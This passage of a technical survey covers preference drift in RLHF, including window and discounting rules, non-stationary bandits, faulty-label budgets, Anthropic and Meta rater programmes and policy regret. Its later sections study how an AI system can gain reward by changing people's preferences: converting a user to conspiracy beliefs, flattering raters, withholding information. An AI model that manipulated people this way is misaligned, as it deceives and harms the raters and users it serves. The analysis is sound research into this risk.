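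Forgetting old observations still removes most of the error that drift adds to a pooled estimate. In the earlier example of a number that rises by 0.1 over a million noisy observations, using a window of about 58,000 observations reduces the total squared-error regret from about 850 to about 36.

After each of S sudden changes, a learner with a window of n labels is wrong for up to about n rounds, and sampling error adds about T/√n to the total regret. The sum Sn + T/√n is smallest, up to a constant, when n = (T/S)^(2/3). With a million labels and ten changes, the window is about 2,150 labels and each term is about 21,500. A learner that restarts on the exact date of each change has regret of only about √(ST), or 3,200. When the developer caused the change, for example by issuing new instructions, restarting is clearly better than discounting old labels.

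### Discounting when the learner chooses the comparisons

NS-DPO learns from the comparisons already in its dataset and does not choose which responses raters see next. Son and colleagues leave the online setting to future work. Their bound also applies to only one date, so it does not measure regret accumulated over time.

Bandit researchers had already combined discounting with exploration. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) presents D-LinUCB, which fits a linear reward by least squares with weights that fall exponentially with age. It then adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's estimate. The algorithm updates a few running sums, so it doesn't need to store past observations.

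*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* extends the approach to link functions such as the logistic. Its algorithm, DOMD-GLB, stores one parameter estimate and one discounted matrix H of past features. It updates the estimate with one small optimisation step per observation, while earlier methods refit to the weighted history in every round. An option with features x gets a bonus proportional to √(xᵀH⁻¹x).

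Discounting H multiplies the evidence about an option by γ in every round in which the learner tries nothing similar. At γ = 0.9999, the option's bonus doubles after about 14,000 such rounds. The growing bonus eventually leads the learner to try the option again, even without any sign of a change in the labels.

In simulations with 5,000 rounds and 30 options per round, the parameter either turned in a full circle or reversed halfway. DOMD-GLB had lower regret than the version without discounting and all the other methods tested.

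The guarantees are weaker than the window rule suggests. If one leaves out the slope constant and the number of features, the regret bound for gradual drift is

T√(1 − γ) + P/(1 − γ)^(3/2).

The window rule would have P/(1 − γ) as its second term. Because of this difference, the rate is P^(1/4) T^(3/4) instead of the window rule's P^(1/3) T^(2/3). For P = 1 and a million rounds, the two rates are about 32,000 and 10,000.

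Drift can do more harm with several features than with a single pair. In the earlier example, a pooled learner inferred a dislike of friendliness that no rater had. If the early responses had differed only half as much in friendliness, the fitted weight on it would have been −1, twice as large as the change in the raters' preferences, instead of −0.5. Discounting doesn't remove this bias until the old labels have almost no weight left, because no later label contradicts them.

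A dataset that covers the same features in every time step avoids this problem. Online RLHF may not, because each round samples from a new model and may never return to the comparisons that would correct the old labels.

The friendliness example also casts doubt on an older result, the rate of P^(1/3) T^(2/3) that Russac and colleagues claim for D-LinUCB. Their proof bounds the bias by the distance the parameter has moved within the window, but the bias in the example exceeds that bound. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* gives a rate of only P^(1/4) T^(3/4) for existing methods of this kind when the available options vary from round to round.

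That paper reaches the faster rate by restarting instead of discounting. It divides the rounds into blocks of length L and treats the drift within each block as model error. Ignoring factors that depend on the features, regret is T/√L from relearning in each block plus LP from the drift. The block length that minimizes this sum is about (T/P)^(2/3), the same as in the window rule.

Neither bandit result applies directly to comparisons, because in both settings the learner picks one option and observes a reward whose average depends on that option alone. One could treat each pair of responses as a single option, described by the difference between their features. The label would then fit the model of DOMD-GLB exactly, so its estimation method carries over, but its rule for choosing options does not. The learner would seek the pair with the highest expected reward, which is the pair whose first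 response is most likely to win. That pair matches the best response against the worst, so raters would keep seeing the worst response, and dueling regret also counts its shortfall.

Always drawing the second response from the reference policy would avoid that problem, but neither paper proves a bound for this design. The block method also needs the average reward to be linear in the features, which is not true of logistic labels. Both proofs assume that the drift does not depend on the rewards the learner observes.

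### A budget for faulty labels

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* keeps the target fixed and lets the labels be wrong. In each of K episodes, the learner produces one response or sequence of actions, and M sources compare it with one from a fixed reference policy. The sources may be raters, experts or reward models. An ideal oracle would prefer the learner's output with probability p*_k, while source m does so with probability p_k^m. Each source may deviate from the oracle by at most ω in total:

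Σ |p_k^m − p*_k| ≤ ω, summed over episodes k = 1 to K.

Within this budget, the deviations can follow any pattern over time and can depend on the learner's past behaviour. Regret is the shortfall in the win rate against the reference policy, as the ideal oracle would judge it.

When the learner knows how its actions change the environment, the paper's algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, up to logarithms and factors for the complexity of the reward class. A language model that writes a single response to a prompt meets this condition, because the response is the text it has chosen. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, so the dependence on K, M and ω is essentially optimal.

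Adding sources reduces noise but not shared error, since all the sources may be wrong in the same direction. With K = 1,000,000 episodes and ω = 500, increasing the number of sources M from one to four reduces √(K/M) from 1,000 to 500. With more than four sources, the faulty labels dominate the bound.

The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons the learner was very uncertain about. A faulty label has little effect where evidence is plentiful, but it can shift the estimate a lot in a poorly explored direction. An optimistic learner that weights all labels equally can then act on the error for many episodes. The paper constructs a case in which such a learner has regret of order ω√K. For K = 1,000,000, M = 1 and ω = 100, this is 100,000, compared with 1,100 for the weighted method. The weights depend on uncertainty, not on a label's age, so they do not favour recent raters.

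The lower bound of order ω comes from a problem with two responses and two versions. In one version, the ideal oracle prefers the first response to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and the second with probability 1/2. In the other version, the responses swap roles. Every source picks either label with equal probability in both versions, so the labels carry no information about which version is real. A source deviates from the oracle by Δ when the learner gives the better response and by zero otherwise, so setting Δ = ω/K keeps the deviation within the budget, provided ω is at most K/4. Averaged over the two versions, any learner gives the worse response half the time and has an expected regret of ΔK/2, or ω/2.

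If ω is a fixed fraction of K, regret must therefore grow in proportion to K. With ω = 0.1K, the learner loses at least 0.05 per episode on average in one of the two versions, however many labels it collects. Sublinear regret requires the average deviation per label to shrink towards zero as more labels are collected, and a rater pool with a constant bias of one percentage point doesn't meet this condition.

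The learner also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. The theorem guarantees the bound, with this limit in place of ω, only if the true ω is below the limit. The paper suggests √(K/M) as a default, since this does not change the order of the bound. For one source and a million episodes, the default allows an average deviation of 0.001. Even with perfect labels for reference, checking a win rate to that precision would take nearly a million comparisons.

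### Changed target or faulty label

Suppose A beats B in 60% of the first 90,000 comparisons and in 45% of the next 10,000. The same labels could arise in two ways. If the developer had just told raters to favour shorter answers, the late labels reflect what it now wants, and the developer should discount the early ones. If a new contractor's staff were rushing, the late labels are errors, and the early ones are the better guide. At τ = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy gives A 12% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

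NS-DPO treats a late label that differs from earlier ones as evidence that the target has changed, while the imperfection budget counts any departure from the one true target as error. The next table applies both measures to a million labels from one source. Up to constants, the drift bound is √T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3), the rate of the window rule, and the budget bound is √K + ω.

| What happened | V | ω | Drift bound | Budget bound |
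|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences shift by 0.1 halfway, for good | 0.1 | 50,000 | 5,600 | 51,000 |
| 1,000 labels are off by 0.3, then return to normal | 0.6 | 300 | 9,400 | 1,300 |
| Every label is off by 0.05 | 0 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 51,000 |

In the first row, ω measures the distance from the original preferences. Even a small lasting change eventually uses up the budget, because every later label adds to the total. A brief fault uses little of the budget but counts as two large changes in the drift measure.

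The two bounds also measure regret against different targets. The drift bound looks excellent in the last row only because it measures regret against the biased labels. The bias is constant, so a method that tracks change can't detect it.

Before choosing, a team therefore has to decide whose judgement, and from what period, defines a good answer. Son and colleagues explicitly give priority to present preferences. The multi-source paper assumes a single ideal oracle and leaves genuine disagreement between groups of people to future work. A team also needs records of what might have changed the labels, such as the dates of new instructions and the makeup of the rater pool. If raters judge the same pairs again at regular intervals, the team can estimate v from their answers, but cannot tell from them whether the model should follow the change.

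Many teams will face both problems at once, but neither paper covers a target that moves while some labels are faulty. Protecting against one problem increases exposure to the other. For example, 1,000 faulty labels that are each off by 0.3 shift the average of a million pooled labels by only 0.0003, but they shift the average of a 10,000-label window by 0.03, three times the error floor in the earlier example.

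## Human comparison collection at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic published an account of its human comparison work in 2022, and Meta did so in 2023. Both accounts are detailed enough to show whether one fixed preference oracle could have produced the labels, though neither is a guide to what these companies do in 2026. In both programmes, labelling conditions changed during collection while the old labels stayed in the training data.

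### A changing pool at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 162,000 comparisons in three stages. Raters first made 86,000 comparisons between answers from a 52-billion-parameter language model without RLHF training. They then made 54,000 between answers that an early preference model had picked from several samples, usually 16. In the last stage, the only one that resembles the online loop of the theorems, they made 22,000 between answers from RLHF models that the researchers retrained roughly every week for about five weeks.

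Most raters were experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 20 of them produced 80% of the early data. The researchers judged these 20 by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not by whether their choices agreed with anyone else's, and kept the good ones as regulars. Freelancers from Upwork brought the regular group to about 30 people. The researchers told raters to choose the more helpful and honest answer, but largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. In a separate red-teaming task, raters tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one.

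Bai and colleagues say that the pool of raters was "not held fixed" and that they expect its quality improved. They were in daily contact with the regular raters and discussed difficult cases with them. Midway through the project they sent raters new suggestions, such as asking for a very short or very long answer and rewarding the model for complying. During the online stage, Upwork raters could also rewrite an answer, and the researchers recorded the rewritten version as preferred to the original. This affected less than 10% of the online data. At every retraining, the team mixed the new comparisons with all the existing ones at equal weight, so the preference model was a pooled estimate.

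The paper gives no agreement figures by week, so it is unknown how much these changes moved the preference probabilities. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons from the first two stages. The final preference model predicted 74% of labels correctly on test data from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better answers, which are harder to tell apart. A shift in the raters' preferences could also lower accuracy, and these figures cannot separate the two causes because each stage used different models.

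Ordinary turnover probably had a small effect. In a typical week, Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the regular group's comparisons. If they and the Upwork freelancers differed by 20 percentage points on some pair, moving from one end of that range to the other would shift the pool's preference by only 1 point. Losing one prolific rater could matter more. If someone who supplies 4% of the labels is replaced by a rater who differs by 50 points on a pair, the pool's preference shifts by 2 points, which exceeds the 0.4 points that the smallest example for Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues can tolerate.

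Rater instructions can matter far more than rater turnover. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. They collected the two kinds of labels in separate datasets, so this was not drift. But a developer who told raters midway through collection to put harmlessness first could expect many preferences to reverse.

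The changing pool also complicates the paper's main evidence for online collection. The researchers trained one model on 44,000 first-stage comparisons and another on a dataset of the same size drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The design rules out dataset size and training settings as explanations, but the second dataset contained more recent labels. If the pool or its tastes had shifted, later raters might have preferred that model partly because people more like themselves had labelled its data. The paper mentions changes in the pool as a possible complication.

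### Fourteen batches at Meta

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger programme. Meta collected 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, for a total of 1,418,091. Raters wrote a prompt, compared answers from two model variants and marked how much better the chosen one was. The paper also lists open-source datasets whose rows add up to 1,502,812 comparisons, which confirms the 1.5 million and 1.4 million that Xiong and colleagues give. (The printed grand total is 1,577 lower than the sum of its rows.)

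Meta selected its raters much more strictly than Anthropic did. Candidates took four tests, covering language skills, sensitive topics, the grading and ranking of answers, and writing. In the third, they had to agree with Meta's own team on at least 27 of 31 questions. A test like this limits drift, since newcomers join only if they share most of the team's judgements, but raters who pass can still differ from each other. If two raters each miss four questions, with none in common, they agree on only 23 of the 31, or 74%.

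Such differences matter because the workforce grew quickly. The last batch was 45 times as large as the first, which *Llama 2* attributes to new raters joining and existing ones getting faster. Even if every rater had become five times as fast, the workforce would still have grown ninefold, and the original raters would have made up at most a ninth of it by the end. When Meta bought written example answers, it found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the resulting model's performance.

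Meta also changed the task over time, asking raters to start with simple prompts and gradually move to harder ones. Over the 14 batches, the share of comparisons that raters marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. Meta attributes this to the models improving until both answers were often good. This is plausible, but newer raters and harder prompts could also have contributed.

Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all its helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample of its safety comparisons and the open-source data. The training data for its 2023 safety reward model included all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which Anthropic's red-teamers had made in 2022. Meta saw no harm from the open-source data in its experiments, which is some evidence that mixing labels from different pools can be safe. However, two reward models from other groups correctly predicted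 53% and 54% of Meta's own helpfulness labels, barely better than chance, while Meta's model predicted 63%. The other models also differed in size and training data, so different raters and guidelines are only one possible reason for the gap.

| | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Bai and colleagues | *Llama 2* |
| Schedule | Roughly weekly updates for about five weeks, after two earlier stages | 14 weekly batches |
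| Comparisons collected | About 162,000, of which 22,000 online | 1,418,091 |
| Choice of raters | Spot checks of conversations | Four tests |
| Instructions | Raters' own judgement, with advice added midway | Separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety |
| Old labels | Kept at equal weight | Kept in the final reward models |
| Agreement | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers | 0.37–0.55 between evaluators |

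Meta's agreement figure comes from its final human evaluations, not from the training labels. The figure is Gwet's AC2, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. It varied with how evenly matched the two models were, and there is no breakdown by week.

### Inconsistent raters and changing raters

Raters who contradict themselves do not necessarily violate the assumption. A fixed oracle returns a random label with a constant probability. If a rater picks answer A with probability p each time, two judgements of the same pair agree with probability

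p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.8, this is 68%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, found that ten participants who repeated 75 comparisons after three days also chose the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had originally found one answer only slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 points even if all the comparisons were independent, but these results can be explained without drift.

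Agreement rates are a poor way to detect drift. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.6 between two sessions, the two judgements agree 56% of the time, the same as if p had been 0.67 throughout. The share of raters who choose A distinguishes these cases, since it falls by 20 points in the first and stays the same in the second. Repeating comparisons after both short and long gaps would also help, because random inconsistency lowers agreement equally at any gap, while steady drift lowers it more as the gap grows.

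*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines why the same person sometimes gave different scores to identical content in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The paper classifies 57% of these cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the content gave the rater no real basis for a stable opinion, as with a chatbot's reply to "Hello". Another 32% are preferences that the rater made up on the spot when several standards could apply. One rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to identical answers that merely repeated the prompt. Only one case, or 2%, was a genuine but unstable preference.

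This breakdown suggests that most self-contradiction is noise, which a fixed oracle allows. It covers only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how common they are. The made-up preferences could also cause drift. If raters have no settled standard for a question, a new guideline or example could change how all of them answer it from then on.

Raters can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each labelled 200 images in a row. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked three people because they showed such patterns, so the data show that the patterns occur but not that they are typical. The images also had correct labels, unlike most comparisons of chatbot answers.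 *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the same concern for RLHF and proposes a way to audit for it.

Rater fatigue does not necessarily cause drift in the sense of the theorems. If raters start their sessions at different times, every batch contains a similar mix of fresh and tired judgements, and the average probabilities stay the same from week to week. A change in shift length or pay, or a new bonus for speed, would change those averages.

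There seems to be no published measurement of preference drift across a live RLHF collection. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and dates needed to measure it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

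### How many of Meta's labels to use

The window rule from the discussion of discounting shows how much an undetected drift could matter in a collection the size of Meta's. If the probability of preferring A to B had moved steadily by 0.1 (an assumed figure) over 1.4 million labels, all comparing A with B, the best window would be about 58,000 labels.

| Labels used | Sampling error | Bias | Sum |
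|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.4 million, no drift | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| All 1.4 million, drift of 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Latest 58,000, drift of 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The error can't fall much below 0.004, however many older labels the developer has. The window rule, which drops factors of 2, would put the error at 0.0008 without drift. So 96% of the labels wouldn't help estimate the current preference.

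Two features of the real programme make this less alarming. The first is its rapid growth, which gave recent labels more influence without any discounting. When the last batch arrived, the average label was 3.7 weeks old, compared with 6.5 weeks if all batches had been the same size. If preferences had moved by equal steps each week, the bias of the pooled estimate would have been 0.028 instead of 0.05. The best window would also have been longer by the end, about 100,000 labels or three days of collection, because more labels arrived for the same amount of drift.

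Meta's labels also covered a wide range of prompts. If they had been split evenly among 1,000 unrelated types of question, each type would have had 1,400 labels. Drift of 0.1 would then raise the lowest possible error from 0.013 to 0.041, a factor of three instead of ten. Using all the labels would give an error of 0.063, so even the best window would reduce the error only moderately. Developers need their old labels more when they have fewer labels for each type of question.

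Discarding old data can also make a model worse at some tasks. Meta trained its third RLHF version only on answers that the second version had generated, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem. Those answers were model outputs, but keeping only a recent window of human labels carries a similar risk. With Meta's schedule, such a window would have removed mostly simple prompts.

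The same schedule would make NS-DPO, the discounting method of Son and colleagues, harder to apply. In the method's UltraFeedback tests, training pairs were randomly assigned to time steps, so early and late data covered the same kinds of prompts. In Meta's data, prompt difficulty was correlated with labeling date. If the labels on easy and hard prompts imply different preferences, it is hard to tell whether raters changed their minds or judge the two kinds of prompt differently. The theorem behind NS-DPO also assumes similar numbers of comparisons in every time step, while Meta's batches grew 45-fold.

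### Frozen models as raters

The experiments in the theory papers cannot show how much drift in human preferences matters, because frozen models supplied the labels. Xiong and colleagues used the reward model UltraRM-13B, and Ye and colleagues used a preference model they built from the language model Llama 3 8B.

A frozen model also differs from people in other ways. On the RewardBench preference benchmark, the Llama 3 preference model chose the right answer in 98.9% of ordinary chat examples but only 65.2% of hard ones. Ye and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of human labellers, who may be unrepresentative or make mistakes when they lack time or care. Neither weakness implies that preferences drift, because a fixed oracle can be both biased and noisy. A fairer test of the theorems would switch to a different reward model partway through the online rounds and measure how long the learner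 takes to adapt.

For some developers, though, the fixed-oracle assumption is accurate. If they aim to optimize for a frozen model's preferences, no drift occurs and the guarantees apply, provided that their other assumptions hold. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic project, used AI feedback to train for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. *TaP* (2025) generates preference labels with language models. In a check on 300 prompts, human raters agreed with one another almost 80% of the time and with models up to 90% of the time, while different models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The fixed-oracle assumption will hold more often as developers rely more on model-generated labels.

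A model judge need not be perfectly consistent for this defence to work. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) had a person and GPT-4o sort the same news articles by topic twice. On Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure with a maximum of 1, the person scored about 0.80 and the model 0.93. The remaining inconsistency is harmless if the judge's probabilities of giving each answer stay constant. These may change if the provider updates the model under the same name, so a developer who wants the guarantee should store a fixed version of the judge.

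The defence is weaker when the judge stands in for people. The guarantee then concerns agreement with a model of earlier raters, whose preferences current raters may no longer share. Kaufmann and colleagues count people's ability to refine the objective during training as an advantage of RLHF. A developer who uses this ability to correct the model's goals is deliberately changing the oracle.

### Repeating the same comparisons

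A team that relies on human raters can measure drift in their judgments directly by including a fixed set of comparisons in every batch. Both answers in each comparison must be stored text, because if a new model generates them each week, a change in the win rate could come from the model instead of the raters.

Bai and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They compared the scores of some of their models with those of similar models from an earlier project and found the new scores closer together. They suggest that the main reason was a different method of sampling answers, but add that the raters may have changed or come to expect more after using better models. Reusing stored answers would have kept the sampling method the same. Stored pairs would also have tested Meta's explanation for the growing share of "unsure" ratings, because that share would have stayed constant on the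 old pairs if better models were the only cause.

To detect a shift from 50% to 55% between two batches, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a team needs about 1,570 independent labels in each:

n ≈ 2 · 0.25 · (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.05² ≈ 1,570.

Over Meta's 14 batches, this comes to about 22,000 labels, or 1.6% of the total. At Anthropic, repeats would have taken up more than a third of the roughly 4,400 comparisons the online stage produced each week. A small team could run the check every month instead.

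The labels must be close to independent, which is difficult with few raters. If 20 people supply all 1,570 labels and each person's choices have a correlation of 0.02, the labels provide only as much information about the wider pool as 620 independent ones would. Having the same people judge the set each time removes much of this problem, but they may remember their earlier answers, and the results show only whether those individuals have changed. Comparing them with newcomers on the same pairs shows the effect of turnover.

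A single average can hide changes that cancel out. If raters come to prefer shorter answers and friendlier ones, some pairs will move up and others down. It is better to group the pairs by how they differ, such as in length or tone, and collect 1,570 labels for each group. Comparing 13 later batches with the first at the 5% level also produces 0.65 false alarms per group on average, even if nothing has changed. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% raises the requirement to about 2,800 labels per group and batch.

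Even a well-designed check detects only fairly large shifts. To confirm the 0.4-point limit from the analysis of Theorem 3, each period would need roughly as many labels on a single pair as Meta collected in total during its largest week.

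## Raters whose preferences respond to the model

A fixed set of stored comparisons can show that raters' preferences have changed, but not whether the model's answers changed them. Dynamic-regret bounds do not address this question either. Saha and Gupta, for example, compute regret from the preference matrices that actually occurred. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024), which lets the learner show more than two options at once, explicitly assumes that preferences are oblivious, meaning they do not depend on what the learner shows.

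If raters' preferences change in response to what they see, a different learner would have faced different preference matrices. Regret computed on the matrices that occurred then compares the learner with an impossible alternative, in which raters see other responses but their preferences still change as if they had seen the original ones.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. Let the loss in round t be f_t(X₁, …, X_t), a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on everything the learner has shown so far. Standard regret compares the learner with a fixed response y by changing only the current choice, so the comparison loss is f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y). Policy regret changes the whole history:

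E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y).

The two measures agree when the losses are oblivious. Otherwise, standard regret can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose that after seeing one particular response, raters dislike whatever comes next. A learner that keeps showing this response has very low standard regret, because every alternative would have done equally badly in each round. Arora and colleagues describe such a learner as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

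No learner can guarantee low policy regret if raters may remember everything. The proof uses a rater whose first impression is permanent. Let y be the learner's most likely first response. If the learner shows y in round 1, its loss is 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If it starts with any other response, its loss is always 0. With two possible responses, the probability of starting with y is at least one half, so expected policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/2. Standard regret is zero because no single later choice would have changed the loss.

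The position improves if the loss depends only on the current response and the previous m. The learner can then take an ordinary bandit algorithm and repeat each of its choices for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. After the first m rounds of a batch, raters react as if they had always seen that response. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

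For EXP3, the best batch length gives regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. With two responses, a million rounds and a maximum loss of 1 per round, the bound is about 0.09 per round if m = 10 but 0.90 if m = 10,000. A guarantee that assumes bounded memory is therefore of little use when raters remember months of answers.

Arora and colleagues also allow a benchmark that switches responses up to S times, with the raters reacting to that sequence. The bound is then of order m(KS)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is the closest counterpart to a dynamic-regret bound, but it assumes the learner observes numerical losses.

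*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) later proved that the slower rate, T^(2/3), is the best possible against an opponent with bounded memory when the learner sees only the loss of its own choice. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013), such an opponent can force the same rate even on a learner that sees the losses of all options.

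Theorists have since extended policy regret to games with changing states. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) again finds linear regret against an opponent that remembers and adapts to the learner's past policies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent's response is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. Applied to raters, this assumption would bring back a version of the fixed preference oracle, because their preferences could change only through a fixed way of reacting to the model.

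*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies a setting closer to human comparisons, in which preferences depend on a state and the pair that the learner shows can affect the next state. The state could describe what a rater has already seen in a session. Over long runs, the pairs' effect on the state raises the best achievable regret by a factor of H^(1/3), where H is the number of steps per session, so a session of 27 comparisons gives a factor of three. The effect can't carry over between sessions, so the result does not cover tastes that build up over months.

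### Two responses and a growing habit

Suppose raters initially give response A a reward of 0.7 and response B a reward of 0.3, so they prefer A 60% of the time. Each time the learner shows a response, that response's reward rises by 0.001, up to a ceiling of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. Suppose also that the learner shows B in every round. This could happen by accident if the reference policy nearly always gives B and raters see hundreds of its answers before the first update.

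B overtakes A after 400 rounds and reaches its ceiling after 600. From then on, raters prefer B 55% of the time. The table gives the learner's total shortfall in reward over a million rounds.

| Standard | Benchmark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regret | The better response in each round, at that round's rewards | 80 |
| Policy regret | A throughout, with raters getting used to A | 100,000 |
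| Initial preferences | A throughout, at the original rewards | 400,000 |

Dynamic regret is close to zero because the raters have come to like what the learner shows. It would have been zero if the learner had shown A throughout, so this measure hardly distinguishes between the two outcomes. Measures of drift don't reveal the problem either, because the preference for B has risen by only 15 percentage points. V is therefore about 0.15, which counts as an easy problem under the dynamic-regret bounds.

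Policy regret does reflect that raters would have been happier with A, but comparisons alone cannot measure it. The learner can infer from the labels that B now leads A by 0.2, but not whether raters value B at 0.9 or at 0.3. Estimating policy regret from comparisons would require a reference response whose value stays the same whatever raters have seen.

Policy regret also does not protect the raters' original preferences. If the two ceilings were swapped, showing B throughout would earn the higher total reward. A learner that kept showing A, the raters' initial choice, would then have a policy regret of about 100,000 because it did not shift their preferences toward B.

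### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice directly in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, by adding a cognitive state θ that covers anything affecting the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ. When no single policy is best under every reachable θ, someone has to decide which θ's judgement counts.

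In their main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates exposure at −100. Once exposed, he becomes a believer and rates further exposure at +100. If the reward at each step is Bob's rating at the time, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him, which he would want only after being converted.

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already contain such incentives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time count each click as the user's judgement at that moment, so they can get more clicks by making users easier to please. In RLHF for language models, raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can get a higher rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or withholding information. Fitting a reward model once and then optimising it avoids a direct incentive to change people's minds, but continues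 to judge answers by people's earlier opinions.

The next table summarises the eight notions of alignment that they compare.

| Notion | Preferences that judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Locks in early views, and can leave people unhappy later |
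| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, if the AI leaves their natural course unchanged | May permit little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
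| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a judgement about which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | All reachable ones, each of which must rate the AI at least as well as inaction | May permit nothing but inaction |

Every notion either allows undesirable influence or risks being too cautious to be useful. Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve this. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation but omits the long-term harm of clickbait, while a long horizon includes that harm but gives the system time to benefit from changing people.

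Dynamic regret corresponds most closely to real-time reward, because both judge each round by the preferences of that round. Unlike real-time reward, dynamic regret takes the sequence of preferences as given, even when the learner influences it. A learner that always shows the current favourite, as myopic reward recommends, therefore has zero regret. The policy that converts Bob has regret only in the first step, so its average regret also tends to zero. Kleine Buening and Saha's benchmark is the current Condorcet winner, regardless of how that arm came to win.

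Judging by the preferences that raters held at the start, which corresponds to initial reward, doesn't always prevent influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him in it.

### Experiments on people who use AI

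This matters for RLHF only if interacting with models changes people's preferences enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The analysis covered only models that did not change. Votes for "both are bad" made up 17.1% of the total, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The rise was similar among the same voters followed over time, at 1.90 points a month, so turnover among voters does not alone explain it.

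The relative judgements were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 points a month. This supports the fixed preference oracle, since a Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward and a general rise in standards would not affect it. But a stable average could hide offsetting shifts in what voters look for, such as length and tone.

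The study is observational, and better models elsewhere are only one possible reason for the higher standards. Part of the study resembles an experiment, because the platform chose which models each voter saw. Seeing stronger models in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next. If exposure does raise standards, it probably does so slowly.

Randomised trials offer better evidence of causation, though they measure attitudes to AI rather than preferences between two answers. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 participants analysed, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for future conversations, compared with 45.5% of those who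 had talked to a person.

A second trial lasted 28 days and included 981 people in the final analysis. Researchers assigned them to daily ChatGPT conversations on one of three kinds of topic. The table shows the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues.

| Conversation topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

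The groups differed noticeably before the trial began, which is surprising under random assignment and may be because the researchers excluded many participants. The analysis adjusted for initial preferences and still found clear differences between the non-personal group and the other two. Participants reported all their own choices, and the trial did not track whom they actually turned to.

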